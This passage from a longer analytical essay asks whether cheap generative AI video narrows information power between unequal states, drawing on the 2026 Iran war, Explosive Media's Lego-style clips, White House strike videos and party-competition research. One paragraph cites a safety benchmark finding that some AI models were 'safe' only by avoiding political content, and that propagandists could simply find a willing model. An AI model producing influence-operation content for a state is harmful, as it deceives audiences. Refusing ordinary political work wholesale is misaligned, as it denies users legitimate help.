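# Does cheap generative media equalize information power between unequal states?

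## Information power and what wealth used to buy

Information power is a state's ability to get what it wants by shaping what audiences at home and abroad see, believe and feel. For most of the twentieth century, it was expensive. A government needed transmitters, studios, translators and correspondents to reach foreigners in their own languages, and only a handful of governments could afford them on a large scale. Generative media tools, AI models that produce video, images, audio or text from a short written prompt, have made part of that work very cheap. Nearly every government and its private supporters can now use them. In the war that the United States and Israel have fought against Iran since February 2026, the Iranian side has used them to make, among other things, Lego-style videos mocking the American president and the Israeli prime minister.

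Cheap tools can benefit weaker states without equalizing information power, which would require narrowing the gap between weaker and stronger states. If a weak state and a strong state each gain ten million viewers, both benefit, but the strong state is as far ahead as before. To tell whether the gap has narrowed, one has to know what it consisted of, and so what the richer states' money was buying.

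### Attraction, coercion and publicity

The older and better-known term is soft power. The American political scientist Joseph Nye (2002), in *The Information Revolution and American Soft Power*, describes it as the power of attraction that comes with ideas, cultures and policies, and contrasts it with the hard power of coercion. Soft power also rests on agenda setting, or deciding which questions people discuss and in what terms. Nye's example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Iraq wanted the world to see a former colony taking back what was its own, much as India had taken Goa from Portugal. In CNN's coverage from Atlanta, however, Saddam Hussein came across as a new Hitler. Nye suggests that Iraq might have had an easier time if the news channel had reported from Baghdad. This counterfactual cannot be tested, but it illustrates the kind of advantage he means.

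Information power and soft power overlap but are not the same. Much soft power lies outside any government's control. Nye calls many aspects of it a by-product of American society, and Hollywood films can embarrass the US government as easily as help it. Information power, by contrast, includes effects that don't depend on attraction, such as fear, ridicule and confusion. Soumya Awasthi, in a May 2026 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes Iranian state media boasting that the country could mobilise more than a million troops and promising American forces a "historic hell". The purpose was to make escalation look dangerous. Such a message can serve Iran's aims even among people who dislike Iran.

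Military power works by destroying things or threatening to. A state can have it without information power, and may win every engagement yet fail to convince its own voters that the fighting was worthwhile. The two also strengthen each other, since a threat works better on an audience that has seen the missiles land.

Publicity is easy to confuse with information power because both involve large numbers, but publicity only means that people saw something. A clip with a hundred million views gives its maker very little information power unless some of those viewers then believe, feel or do something the maker wanted. Awasthi argues that America's long-term information power depends on whether people find its communications "more trustworthy, not merely louder". That is a contestable theory about where the power comes from, and the definition does not exclude states that gain information power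 by being loud.

### What the money bought

Governments have long paid to reach foreign audiences. Nye traces the practice to France, which founded the Alliance Française in 1883 to repair its prestige after losing a war to Prussia. Radio drew many governments into foreign-language broadcasting in the 1920s, and Nazi Germany perfected the propaganda film in the 1930s. The United States set up a propaganda committee during the First World War but abolished it afterwards, and built permanent institutions such as the radio station Voice of America only during the Second World War and the Cold War.

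By the early 2020s the largest of these institutions in the West was the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), the federal body that oversees Voice of America, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and several sister networks. According to USAGM's *Audience and Impact Overview for 2025* (2025), it had a budget of $866.9 million in the 2024 fiscal year, 4,766 employees and programmes in 63 languages. Its networks reached 427 million people a week, which works out to about two dollars of yearly budget for each weekly user. Iran was its fifth-largest national audience, with 12.2 million people. The agency counts each person once, however many programmes they use, so its audience figure can't be compared directly with the view counts that social media platforms publish.

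Besides staff and languages, much of the money paid for getting the programmes to people. The American output was carried by 4,886 local television, radio and digital affiliates, and USAGM also funded software that let 46 million people a month get around their governments' internet blocks. In USAGM's surveys, 76 percent of Voice of America's weekly audience said the broadcasts had helped them form opinions on important issues. Because these people had already chosen to tune in and were reporting on their own opinions, the figure is better evidence of a loyal audience than of changed views.

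Britain did something similar for less. The BBC World Service had a budget of £358 million for 2025-26, about 1,657 staff, services in 43 languages and 313 million weekly users, according to the National Audit Office's *The BBC World Service’s savings programmes* (2025). Its budget was a little over a pound per weekly user. The same audit describes cuts that come close to a natural experiment on what such money buys. In 2022-23 the World Service closed its radio output in 13 languages and its television output in six, as part of a £28.5 million round of savings. Its audience fell by 47 million in a year, and the BBC attributed 30 million of that fall to the closures. The estimate is the BBC's own, and the savings included more than the closed stations. Still, the World Service lost those people because it closed the channels that reached them, not because its journalism got worse. It hoped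 they would move to its websites and social media accounts, but its digital audience also shrank, by 11 percent between 2021-22 and 2024-25.

Russia and China appear to be the biggest spenders. *Russia and China flood airwaves as BBC World Service funding weakens*, a 2026 release from the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, estimates that the two countries together spend £6 billion to £8 billion a year on global media, roughly 17 to 22 times the World Service's budget. The committee added that trust in both countries' state broadcasters had risen markedly in recent years while trust in the BBC had stayed level. Iran also funds broadcasters aimed at foreign audiences, including Press TV in English and Al-Alam in Arabic, so it already had some international reach before generative media.

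Rich states also paid for things that do not appear in any broadcaster's accounts. They could advertise abroad, hire public relations firms, launch satellites, and keep reporters in expensive places for years. A rich society also supports a film and television industry that no ministry has to pay for, because audiences at home cover the cost of productions that are then shown abroad. The American advantage in film was never the number of films made, however. Nye points out that India made many more than Hollywood, and that no amount of distribution could turn them into worldwide hits.

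Money did not always buy influence. Japan's public broadcaster NHK launched an English-language satellite service, and Nye reports that it failed because its news lagged behind that of the commercial networks. Qatar, by contrast, allowed Al Jazeera to broadcast uncensored news to an Arab world used to state television. The station became wildly popular, and Nye credits it with real influence on American diplomacy in the region. Al Jazeera shows that a small state can compete with large ones, but Qatar is also very rich. The station's success suggests, more specifically, that a broadcaster can gain a lot by supplying frank reporting to an audience that has lacked it.

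Wealthy democracies were cutting their spending on international broadcasting just as the new tools were arriving. The World Service's budget fell by 21 percent in real terms between 2021-22 and 2025-26. The American cuts were much more abrupt. After an executive order of 14 March 2025, the administration cancelled the grants of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and other networks and put Voice of America staff on leave, as senators complained in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz. For the 2026 fiscal year, the White House asked Congress for $153 million to pay for an "orderly shutdown", according to USAGM's *Agency Financial Report*. Congress instead reached a bipartisan agreement in January 2026 to keep the agency going at about three-quarters of its earlier funding, as Nyidon reported in *Congress approves $653 million for VoA, RFA and other USAGM broadcasters*.

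Congressional funding does not necessarily put anyone on air. Hong (2026), in *Taxpayers are still paying $1.6 million a week*, found that in October 2026 some 420 Voice of America employees were still being paid while the agency kept them from working. In Iran's case, the agency's plan for meeting its legal minimum left two Persian-language positions in place until the fighting of June 2025 began, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Agency Kept Two Persian Speakers Until a War Started* (2026), a weaker source because it is a blog's summary of an inspector general's findings.

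Because of these cuts, comparing 2016 with 2026 cannot isolate the effect of cheap video. If Iran did better against the United States in 2026 than it would have ten years earlier, cheap video may be the reason, but it may also be that the United States had dismantled much of its own apparatus for communicating with Iranians.

### From film crew to prompt

A generative model learns statistical patterns from a large collection of existing media and produces new media that fit a prompt. A propagandist can use a language model to draft and translate a script, an image model to draw the characters, and a video model to turn each drawing into a shot a few seconds long. Other models generate the narration and a song, and one person edits the pieces together on an ordinary computer. That person now does work that once required a studio with animators, actors, musicians and translators.

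Video was the last step to become usable. In 2023, public tools made short, silent clips in which faces melted and hands had extra fingers. OpenAI opened its video model Sora to the public in December 2024, and in May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which also generated speech and sound effects. A small team could therefore probably first make short videos that strangers would willingly watch sometime between late 2024 and mid-2025, and a little earlier for cartoons, where viewers forgive more flaws. Veo 3 came out about three weeks before the first of the two wars with Iran.

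A product is commoditized when sellers offer it so widely and cheaply that owning it gives nobody a lasting advantage. In wedding photography, for example, owning a good camera and knowing how to work it was enough to get hired when such cameras were expensive and difficult to use. Now wedding guests carry good cameras in their pockets. Photographers still make a living, but they compete on their eye, their manner with nervous families and recommendations from past clients. Cameras are more useful than ever, but owning a good one no longer sets a photographer apart.

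Generative tools have made animation, dubbing and basic translation cheaper, but not the rest of what states used to pay for. They cannot put a correspondent in a city under bombardment, sign up an affiliate station, or supply decades of accurate reporting for listeners to remember. How far the tools can narrow the gap between states depends on how much of it came from production. The World Service's loss of 30 million audience members suggests that much of it came from other things.

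### The two wars with Iran

Most of the recent evidence comes from two wars, the second of which has not ended. The first, the Twelve-Day War, began on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, nuclear scientists and military commanders. The United States also bombed nuclear sites, and a ceasefire ended the war on 24 June. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel struck again. Their stated aims were regime change and the destruction of Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). The strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son succeeded him. Iran fired on Israel, on American bases and on Arab states that host them, and shut the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. A ceasefire followed on 7-8 April and an American naval blockade on 13 April. On 17 June the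 two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, but it soon began to break down, and President Trump declared the ceasefire "over" on 8 July, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). American forces struck on 30 August for the first time since July, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). After his party's heavy losses in the November midterm elections, Trump hinted that diplomacy might avert another major round of fighting, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). In early December the talks had stalled, and the blockade and limited strikes continued.

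The House of Commons Library warns that restricted internet and media access inside Iran makes reports of specific events hard to verify, which limits this war's use as evidence. Much more is known about what Iran showed foreigners than about what Iranians saw.

The two sides are very unequal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in 2024 the United States spent $997 billion on its armed forces, Israel $46.5 billion and Iran $7.9 billion. The American economy produced about $29 trillion that year, roughly sixty or seventy times as much as Iran's, which is estimated at $400 billion to $500 billion depending on the exchange rate. The collapse of Iran's currency in December 2025 has probably widened the ratio since. Israel's economy was also slightly larger than Iran's, though Israel has about a ninth of the population. By November 2026 the Pentagon put the cost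 of the war at $48.3 billion, about six years of Iranian military spending at the 2024 rate.

Those ratios measure what each side could afford to spend on foreign audiences rather than what it spent. American international broadcasting cost $763 million in the 2025 fiscal year, which was 0.011 percent of federal spending according to USAFacts, which compiles government data. The Pentagon's bill for the war is more than sixty times as large.

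## The argument that cheap tools equalize states

Many commentators on the 2026 war believe that cheap AI tools let Iran hold its own against a far richer opponent in the contest for public opinion. They rarely set out the steps that lead from cheap video to a narrower gap. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Money bought states persuasion mainly by paying for production.
2. Production is now cheap for every state.
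3. Cheap content finds an audience.
4. The content persuades that audience, meaning that it measurably changes attitudes or behaviour.
5. Those changes alter outcomes, such as an election, an alliance or the length of a war.

The conclusion is that cheap tools narrow the gap in information power between weaker and stronger states.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026), a safety test of 17 AI models, starts from something close to the first two premises. According to the paper, influence operations, which are organized efforts to shape an audience's views, used to need large budgets and many staff because people had to make the content by hand. AI models now produce it in dozens of languages at very little cost per item. This is plausible for a covert operation made up mostly of people typing posts, but less so for a broadcaster like the BBC World Service, which lost about 30 million people by closing the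 channels that reached them. *InfoOps Bench* also found that many of the safer models were safe only because they avoided political content altogether. Premise 2 therefore also requires a government to find a model that will do the work, which is probably not hard with so many available.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so doubts about each one add up quickly. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all five together about a 33 percent chance.

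The argument also has a logical gap, because even if every premise is true, cheap tools help the stronger state as well as the weaker one. *InfoOps Bench* calls AI a "force multiplier", and when both sides have it, it multiplies the force of both. The stronger side may even use it better. *Can AI help Russia Decisively Improve its Information War Against the West?*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that Russian AI enthusiasts complain in online chats about the limits of Russia's own AI platforms and worry that the West is more proficient.

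The comparison between the two states therefore depends on premise 1. If money bought persuasion mainly by paying for production, and everyone can now produce for next to nothing, a rich state's extra money should buy little extra persuasion. But the rich state could spend the same money on making twenty times as many videos, and whether the extra videos would help depends on how audiences treat them.

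### Three meanings of "equalize"

People who say that cheap tools equalize states can mean that the weaker state gains in absolute terms, that the ratio between the two narrows, or that they become equal. Suppose a strong state has 100 million viewers abroad and a weak one has 5 million. If both audiences grow tenfold, the weak state gains 45 million viewers, but the strong state's audience is still twenty times as large. If the strong state's audience only doubles while the weak state's grows tenfold, the ratio falls to four to one, but the strong state's lead grows from 95 million viewers to 150 million.

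The ratio between two states' audiences is the best measure of whether the gap has narrowed, because their messages often compete for the same people's time. If both audiences grow by the same number of people, the difference between them stays the same, but the smaller state's share of the combined audience rises.

An absolute gain can still matter a great deal. If turning a few million more Americans against the war would shorten it, Iran could get something it wanted even if the United States stayed far ahead by every measure of reach. Many arguments about whether Iran "won" online seem to be partly about whether to count its absolute gain or its reach relative to the United States.

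Nye (2010) made much the same distinction about the internet in *Cyber Power*. He wrote that the low price of entry gives smaller actors more capacity to exercise hard and soft power online than they have in many older domains, and that the largest powers are unlikely to dominate the internet as they have dominated the sea or the air. But he added that "diffusion of power does not mean equality of power", so smaller actors gain, and may narrow the gap, without reaching parity.

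### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates which changes narrow the gap. A strong state has a budget of 100 and a weak state has a budget of 5. Each spends its whole budget on making propaganda items, and its influence is its share of all the items audiences see. The unit cost is the cost of one more item. The entry cost is what a state must spend before it can make its first item, for example on a studio and a trained crew.

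| Assumptions | Strong state's items | Weak state's items | Weak state's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry cost, unit cost 1 | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| No entry cost, unit cost 0.1 | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| Entry cost 4, unit cost 1 | 96 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Entry cost 0.4, unit cost 0.1 | 996 | 46 | 4.4% |
| Same costs, but audiences notice at most 50 items a side | 50 | 46 | 47.9% |
| Same limit, with items weighted by credibility (0.9 and 0.3) | 45 | 13.8 | 23.5% |

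If the unit cost falls to a tenth and nothing else changes, both states make ten times as many items, so the weak state's share of the total stays the same. If the entry cost is F, that share is (5 − F) ÷ (105 − 2F). The unit cost cancels out of the formula because it changes both states' output by the same factor.

An entry cost of 4 hurts the weak state far more because it takes four-fifths of that state's budget and only a twenty-fifth of its rival's. When both costs fall tenfold, the weak state's share rises from 1.0 to 4.4 percent, entirely because of the lower entry cost. The ratio between the two states narrows from 96:1 to about 22:1. However cheap the tools become, it cannot fall below 20:1, the ratio of their budgets.

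Only the limit on attention brings the two states close to parity. Audiences notice just 50 of the strong state's 996 items, but they notice nearly all of the weak state's. Cheap tools let the weak state approach that limit, which the strong state had already passed. At the old costs, audiences would have noticed one item from the weak state and 50 from the strong state, or 2 percent as many.

This result depends on how attention is limited. If audiences instead notice 100 items in total, drawn at random from the 1,042 the two states post, the weak state gets about four and its share stays at 4.4 percent. Near-parity appears only when attention to each state is limited separately, as when a news programme shows one clip from each government, or when viewers tire of one side's material before the other's. Real social media feeds probably fall between these cases.

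The weak state gains less if it has less credibility, meaning that audiences are less ready to believe it because of its record and independence. If viewers give its items a third of the weight they give the strong state's, its share drops to about 23 percent, which is still far above 1 percent. The weights could also favour the weak state, for instance if its opponent had a reputation for lying.

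In this model, falling entry costs and saturated attention narrow the gap, but cheapness alone does not. The model leaves out everything money buys besides items, including advertising, satellite slots and friendly owners of television stations. Adding those would usually help the richer state.

### Keohane and Nye's objections in 1998

People made an earlier version of this argument as the internet spread. In *Power and Interdependence in the Information Age* (1998), Nye and his fellow political scientist Robert Keohane wrote that the "new conventional wisdom" was that the information revolution had a levelling effect. By reducing costs, economies of scale and barriers to entry, the revolution was supposed to weaken large states and strengthen small states and non-state groups. Keohane and Nye disagreed for four reasons.

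They began with economies of scale. Soft power depends heavily on films and television programmes, and a large, established entertainment industry can make and distribute these more cheaply per viewer than a small one. They therefore expected the United States to keep dominating both markets.

Their next reason was that finding out something new often still required a large investment, even though spreading existing information had become cheap. In intelligence gathering, for example, the United States, Britain and France had capabilities that dwarfed those of other countries. They noted that a fast follower in business can sometimes beat the first mover, but in contests between states it is usually better to be first.

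Being first also lets a country set the standards that others must follow. Keohane and Nye cited the use of English on the internet and the domain name system, both of which reflected the early American lead.

Their last reason concerned armed force. Off-the-shelf technology gives small states and terrorist groups capabilities that used to be expensive, and it makes large states more vulnerable. But a country that can combine satellites, fast computers and precision weapons gains a decisive advantage, and they expected the United States to keep its lead in doing so. They rejected the claim that the information revolution had equalized power among states: "If anything, it has had the opposite effect."

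Generative media most directly affect the economies of scale. They cut the cost of making watchable content, which weakens the big studios' advantage in production but not in distribution. Gathering new information still costs money, because an AI model cannot find out what happened in a bombed city. It can make a convincing picture of what might have happened, and that picture competes with real reporting at a tiny fraction of the price. Keohane and Nye did not discuss this possibility. Standards still favour the country whose companies run the main platforms. The military argument is mostly about hard power, but it has some bearing on persuasion, because a government with good satellites can publish evidence that its opponent cannot match.

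Keohane and Nye also conceded to the other side that soft power was likely to depend less on material resources in future. They argued that plentiful information produces a "poverty of attention", so power passes to those whom people trust to sort the true and important from the rest. They contrasted the BBC's reputation with that of state radio in Baghdad, Beijing and Havana. In the terms of the illustration, they had already allowed for saturated attention and credibility weights, and they thought the weights would favour open societies.

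The last part of that forecast, which described authoritarian states as "typically among the laggards" in the information revolution, has held up less well than the rest. In 2026, British members of Parliament reported rising trust in Russian and Chinese state broadcasters, which suggests otherwise. Credibility may still be important even if the forecast was wrong about which states would have it.

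The early debate also had little evidence to draw on. Mayer-Schönberger and Brodnig (2001) complained in *Information Power* that the evidence for a shift of influence away from governments was anecdotal, and that the "transmission belt" between technological change and political outcomes remained largely unexplored. Premises 3, 4 and 5 make up that transmission belt, and they still get little attention in most claims about the Iran war.

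### Small parties and large parties online

Political scientists found a better test in elections, where small and large parties compete in public and the vote count measures the result. Under the equalization hypothesis, cheap online tools let small parties make up for having less money and press coverage. Under the rival normalization hypothesis, large parties carry their advantages onto the internet and continue to dominate there.

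Findings on whether the internet equalizes competition between political parties have changed over time, as Gibson and McAllister (2015) describe in *Normalising or Equalising Party Competition?* A study of the 1997 British election found that the internet gave small parties more equal exposure than other media did. Then voters came online, large parties hired professionals to build elaborate websites, and by the mid-2000s most studies supported normalization, the view that large parties dominate online as they do offline. Social media, which cost nothing to join, revived hopes for equalization.

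Gibson and McAllister tested this cycle with surveys of Australian election candidates between 2001 and 2010. In 2010, 83 percent of candidates from the conservative Liberal–National coalition and 69 percent from Labor had a personal website, compared with 31 percent of Greens. The Greens were ahead on social networking sites, with 62 percent against just under half for the others, though that difference could have been due to chance. After allowing for incumbency, local party workers and traditional campaigning, Labor candidates with a personal website had a vote share a little over two percentage points higher than those without one. Green candidates who used more social media tools also did better, but by less than half a point for a typical increase in use.

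Neither figure proves that the tools won votes because, as Gibson and McAllister acknowledge, a good website may simply be a sign of a well-run campaign. They concluded that the overall trend was towards normalization, though social media softened it.

If states follow the same cycle, the Iran war may have taken place in the early phase, when a nimble newcomer does well and the large players have not yet adapted. AI video became good enough for propaganda only in 2024 or 2025. The newcomer's advantage would be real, but it would fade as the large players adapted.

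*Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI* (Kruschinski and Votta, 2026) is the newest study in this line of research, and it is about generative media themselves. It covers 68,994 Facebook and Instagram posts by 37 German parties from the four weeks before the federal election of February 2025. Software flagged posts with images that might be AI-generated, and trained coders confirmed 945 of them. This is probably an undercount because the software misses some.

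Minor parties used AI images or video in 9.2 percent of their posts and major parties in 1.1 percent, so the cheap tool appealed more to parties with less money. But three small parties made 164 of the minor parties' 181 AI posts, and most of the others made none. The right-wing Alternative for Germany, a major party with a substantial budget, used AI in 7 percent of its posts, so a lack of money cannot explain its choice.

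Posts with AI images drew about 34 percent more likes, comments and shares than other posts, with no sign that the increase differed between minor and major parties. When every party gains the same percentage, the ratio between them doesn't change. A post that would have had 1,000 interactions gets 1,340, and one that would have had 100 gets 134. These data match the unit-cost row of the illustration.

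The study is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because it includes so few AI posts from minor parties that its estimate for them is imprecise. The data are consistent with minor parties' AI posts drawing anywhere from about 17 percent less engagement than their other posts to about 120 percent more, compared with 34 percent more for major parties. The study also doesn't establish whether the AI images caused the extra engagement or whether parties used them on subjects that were already popular.

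*Online electoral competition in different settings*, a systematic comparison of earlier studies, suggests why the results vary so much. It links findings of normalization mostly to offline conditions that favour major parties, above all the electoral system. Findings of equalization tended to come from places where minor parties were treated better online than offline. If the same holds for states, cheap tools would help most when a government's older routes to foreign audiences are largely closed.

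The result also depends on the measure used. *Normalizing or equalizing?*, a study of Facebook campaigning in the 2015 Israeli election, found that dominant parties led peripheral ones on every indicator when the two were compared directly, which fits normalization. The same data looked different when measured against expectations. A weak state can likewise do much better than expected and remain far behind, and journalists are more likely to write about the surprise than about the remaining gap.

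Findings about political parties apply only roughly to states. Parties compete for one electorate under one set of laws, and none of them can bomb its rivals or cut off the internet. But research on parties can use vote counts to measure outcomes, which research on states mostly lacks.

### The case for and the case against in 2026

Mehdi Salami makes the boldest current case for equalization in *Paradigm Shift in Media Warfare* (2026). Its publisher, IPIS, is a research institute of Iran's foreign ministry, so he is writing about his own side, though the institute presents the views as his. He argues that memes and AI video let Iran produce content at far lower cost as events unfold and adjust its story as the war changes. He writes that this enables a country with limited media resources "to compete with powerful actors on the global stage".

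Salami's case is stronger than most because he addresses the obvious objections. He answers the objection that funny videos do not change deep beliefs by arguing that influencing what people see and discuss matters more. He answers the objection that cartoons lack credibility by arguing that online, whether people will share something and relate to it has often replaced credibility. If he is right about both, premise 4 is much easier to satisfy and the credibility weights in the illustration should be nearly equal.

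His evidence for the second reply, however, is that the videos spread widely and engaged Western audiences. This shows that people will watch and share material from a source they may not trust, but not that it influences them as much as material from a source they trust, which is the point in dispute.

Sima Aghazadeh, in *Iran’s Plastic Propaganda Coup*, published by the NUS Middle East Institute in Singapore, concludes that Iran's Lego-style clips show how a state with few resources can "win the propaganda war" using AI tools and open platforms. But she attributes much of their success to cultural knowledge. The team behind the clips, fewer than ten young Iranians, knew American rap, video games and internet humour well, while American depictions of Iran relied on worn stereotypes. Anyone can buy the software, so the clips stood out because their makers understood the other side's culture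 and the Americans did not. *What to learn from Iran’s outperformance in its meme war* (2026), published in The Strategist by an Australian policy institute, makes a similar point about the White House, which also posted memes during the war but aimed them at Americans who were already inclined to support it. On these accounts, cheap tools gave Iran an opportunity, but its success also depended on its skill and on American mistakes.

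The best argument against equalization comes from Jessica Brandt, who used to direct the US intelligence community's centre on foreign influence. In *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back*, she accepts that Iran's material is clever, often funny and hard to rebut, but says that reach does not necessarily mean persuasion and that Iran's approach works partly because the environment suits it. She argues that the United States is using up its soft power faster than it replaces it, and that Iran is exploiting divisions among Americans that were already deep. The format also favours underdogs, and the United States cannot credibly present itself as one.

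Brandt's argument is strong because it offers a different cause for Iran's success without needing to deny that success. If the gap narrowed because the stronger state damaged its own position, cheap tools may have sped up the narrowing without being its main cause. In *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, the security company Recorded Future supports part of this from the Iranian side, judging that AI made Iranian propaganda faster, more polished and wider in reach, but that Iran's power still comes from methods it used long before AI.

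Benjamin Jensen, Nico Vacca and Jose Macias reach a more hopeful conclusion for the United States in *How to Lose an Information War in 10 Days*, published by CSIS, a Washington policy institute. They concede that Iran counterattacked effectively online, but argue that free societies have a lasting advantage in credibility and alliances if they rebuild the institutions that use it. "In modern war, credibility is combat power," they write. Keohane and Nye held a similar view in 1998. Their argument is weaker evidence against equalization than Brandt's, because it describes an advantage that the United States could have but, by their own account, did not manage to use.

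If Salami is right, a poor state with witty, well-aimed clips should do well against almost any rich opponent in the next war, whereas Brandt's explanation implies that the same clips should achieve much less against an opponent with a popular cause and a good reputation. The Iran war alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because cheap tools and an unpopular American war arrived at the same time.

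## Production quality after generative tools

Production quality is the polish, fluency and storytelling of a piece of media, apart from whether it is true. If cheap tools have removed rich states' lead in production quality, the second premise of the equalization argument holds. But a weak state that catches up gains little if production quality was never what persuaded people.

Explosive Media, the Tehran group behind the best-known Lego-style videos, is the standard example of a small team catching up. It worked with human presenters for months before switching to AI animation in the same week that the White House was publishing its own war videos.

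### Explosive Media before and after Lego

The fullest account of the group is *Explosive Media*, an analysis by RRM Canada, the unit of Canada's foreign ministry that tracks foreign influence operations. Explosive Media opened its Telegram and Instagram accounts on 25 June 2025, a day after the ceasefire that ended the Twelve-Day War. Its first videos were about a minute long and showed human hosts talking about the war in Farsi. Few people watched them. On 7 March 2026, a week into the second war, the group switched to English-language AI videos with Lego-style figures. View counts rose quickly, and the group also opened accounts on TikTok, Threads, Spotify and other services. It still makes Farsi videos for Telegram, some with hosts and some with Lego figures.

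In an interview with the group's spokesman that the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline republished, the BBC dates the first videos to early 2025. RRM Canada's slightly different date is probably more reliable because it refers to the opening of particular accounts.

RRM Canada's audience figure is less firm. It estimates that at least 83 million "users" saw the Lego-style videos in March 2026, but the same analysis also refers to 83 million "total views". If the figure counts views, fewer people saw the videos, perhaps far fewer, because one person can watch several clips. Because platforms often removed clips, RRM Canada thinks 200 million users probably saw at least one of the videos that month, but it does not explain how it got from 83 million to 200 million.

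The switch is a poor before-and-after test of AI animation because the group changed its language, audience, format and music at the same time, just as a much larger war began. Comparing its Farsi Lego videos with its Farsi hosted videos would be fairer, but RRM Canada gives no separate view counts for them. Google's Veo 3 came out a month before Explosive Media opened its accounts, yet the group kept filming human hosts for more than eight months. Perhaps the early models were not good enough for a two-minute story, but being able to buy the tools did not by itself make anyone in the group famous.

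The tools made the clearest difference in speed. A spokesman said that the group, working full time, could make a two-minute video in about 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal's *Legos at War* (2026). The team has fewer than ten people, so each video takes at most ten person-days of labour. Even at American wages, that would cost perhaps $5,000, excluding software. Fast topical animation existed before AI, but the American cartoon *South Park*, which has long made 22-minute episodes in about six days, has a whole studio.

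Estimates of the group's output differ. IranWire, a news site run by Iranian journalists abroad, reported at least two videos a week, which would mean about 18 between the switch and 11 May. Small Wars Journal counted about ten by that date. Both totals are small. One day of the US Agency for Global Media's 2024 budget, about $2.4 million, would pay for several hundred such videos at $5,000 each. The American government could easily afford to make more videos than Explosive Media, so Iran's success cannot have come from making more than its opponent could.

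### The dispute over state ties

Explosive Media calls itself an independent outlet and asks its audience for cryptocurrency donations. Its spokesman, who uses the name "Mr Explosive", said the same in a November 2026 interview with CGTN, the English-language channel of Chinese state television. He said the group earns money from music sales and licensing, and claimed that a member of the American armed forces gives it part of his monthly pay, according to Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026), a report from a Persian-language news site. In the spring, he had first denied to the BBC that he worked for the government, then admitted under questioning that the regime was a "customer". In earlier messages he had told the BBC that Iranian officials had directly commissioned several projects.

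RRM Canada went further and concluded that the group is "likely linked" to Saeed Jalili, a hardline politician who represents the supreme leader on Iran's Supreme National Security Council. It based this on Jalili's apparent connection to a man who presented more than twenty of the group's Farsi videos, including the earliest. In March 2026, one of the group's Lego videos on Instagram listed as a collaborator an account whose owner strongly resembles the presenter. Instagram adds collaborators only with their consent. The account's owner had worked on Jalili's social media team during the 2024 presidential campaign, and in June 2025 he appeared on a Telegram channel belonging to Jalili, telling its subscribers to follow him at Explosive Media.

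This is decent evidence that someone in Jalili's circle helped launch the group, but weaker evidence that the state runs it, since a campaign worker can start a media company without funding from his old employer. RRM Canada nonetheless says in its opening summary that it has "directly linked" the operation to the Iranian state, a stronger claim than its own finding of a likely link.

Other evidence is circumstantial and points the same way. Mahsa Alimardani, who works on AI video evidence at the human rights group WITNESS, argues that nobody in Iran could get the bandwidth to make and upload such videos during the internet shutdown without official or unofficial cooperation (McNeil, 2026, *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*, Associated Press). The spokesman told the BBC that he was using "journalist internet" granted by the government. Recorded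 Future reports that Tasnim, a news agency controlled by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, reposted the videos almost as soon as they appeared. Early clips also carried a watermark with the name of a film foundation affiliated with the Guards. The group says the words, which mean "Chronicles of Victory", were only the title of its first two videos.

Recorded Future judges that the government very likely contracts with or co-opts groups like this one. That would explain both the admission and the denials, because a company can sell to a government without belonging to it. The exact arrangement matters little to the equalization argument, since Iran got the videos either for a small contractor's fee or for nothing.

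People other than Explosive Media also make Lego-style videos. A nurse in Milwaukee makes similar pro-Iranian clips and has 180,000 followers, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026), which relays a New York Post story. The Press Project, a Greek site sympathetic to Explosive Media, mentions in an interview with the videos' makers that a Greek group campaigning to close the American base at Souda Bay has taken up the style. These imitators are good evidence that one person with a day job can now make such videos. They also make it harder to say how much of the Lego videos' popularity is attributable to Iran.

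### The White House's strike videos

The American government was making short videos too. On Friday 6 March, the day before Explosive Media's switch, White House accounts published six posts that combined footage of strikes on Iran with clips from films, television shows, sports broadcasts and music (Air Force Times, 2026). The most prominent, captioned "Justice the American Way", lasts 42 seconds and opens with the line "Wake up, Daddy's home" from *Iron Man*. It then cuts rapidly between heroes from *Top Gun: Maverick*, *Gladiator*, *Braveheart* and *John Wick* and military footage of real explosions, according to The Times of Israel's *Lights, camera, airstrike*. Other posts used the video games Call of Duty and Wii Sports. One ended with "Flawless victory" from the fighting game Mortal Kombat, according to Axios' *The gamification of war* (2026).

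Some people whose work appeared in the videos objected, including the director Ben Stiller, who asked the White House to remove a clip of his film *Tropic Thunder*. But its spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the White House would continue "showcasing" the destruction of Iranian missiles and factories, according to Interaksyon's *SpongeBob, Iron Man and Call of Duty*, which carries a Reuters report. One of the videos included military footage from outside the current conflict, according to the same report. In July, when American strikes resumed, President Trump posted several videos of explosions across Iran, according to Axios' *Trump revels in fire and might while selling the Iran war's end* (2026).

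Many people saw these posts. "Justice the American Way" had more than 64 million views on X within two weeks, PBS reported. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that White House videos had produced over two billion impressions in a few days, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions*. An impression is one appearance of a post on a screen, so one person can account for dozens. The 64 million views can't be compared directly with RRM Canada's 83 million, because that total covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube but not X.

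By any ordinary standard, the American clips had better raw material. They used scenes from films, some of which cost over $100 million to make, and strike footage that only the American military could supply. Yet an editor could put a clip together in an afternoon, so the White House could make polished videos cheaply without needing much AI.

### Polish, story, humour and cultural knowledge

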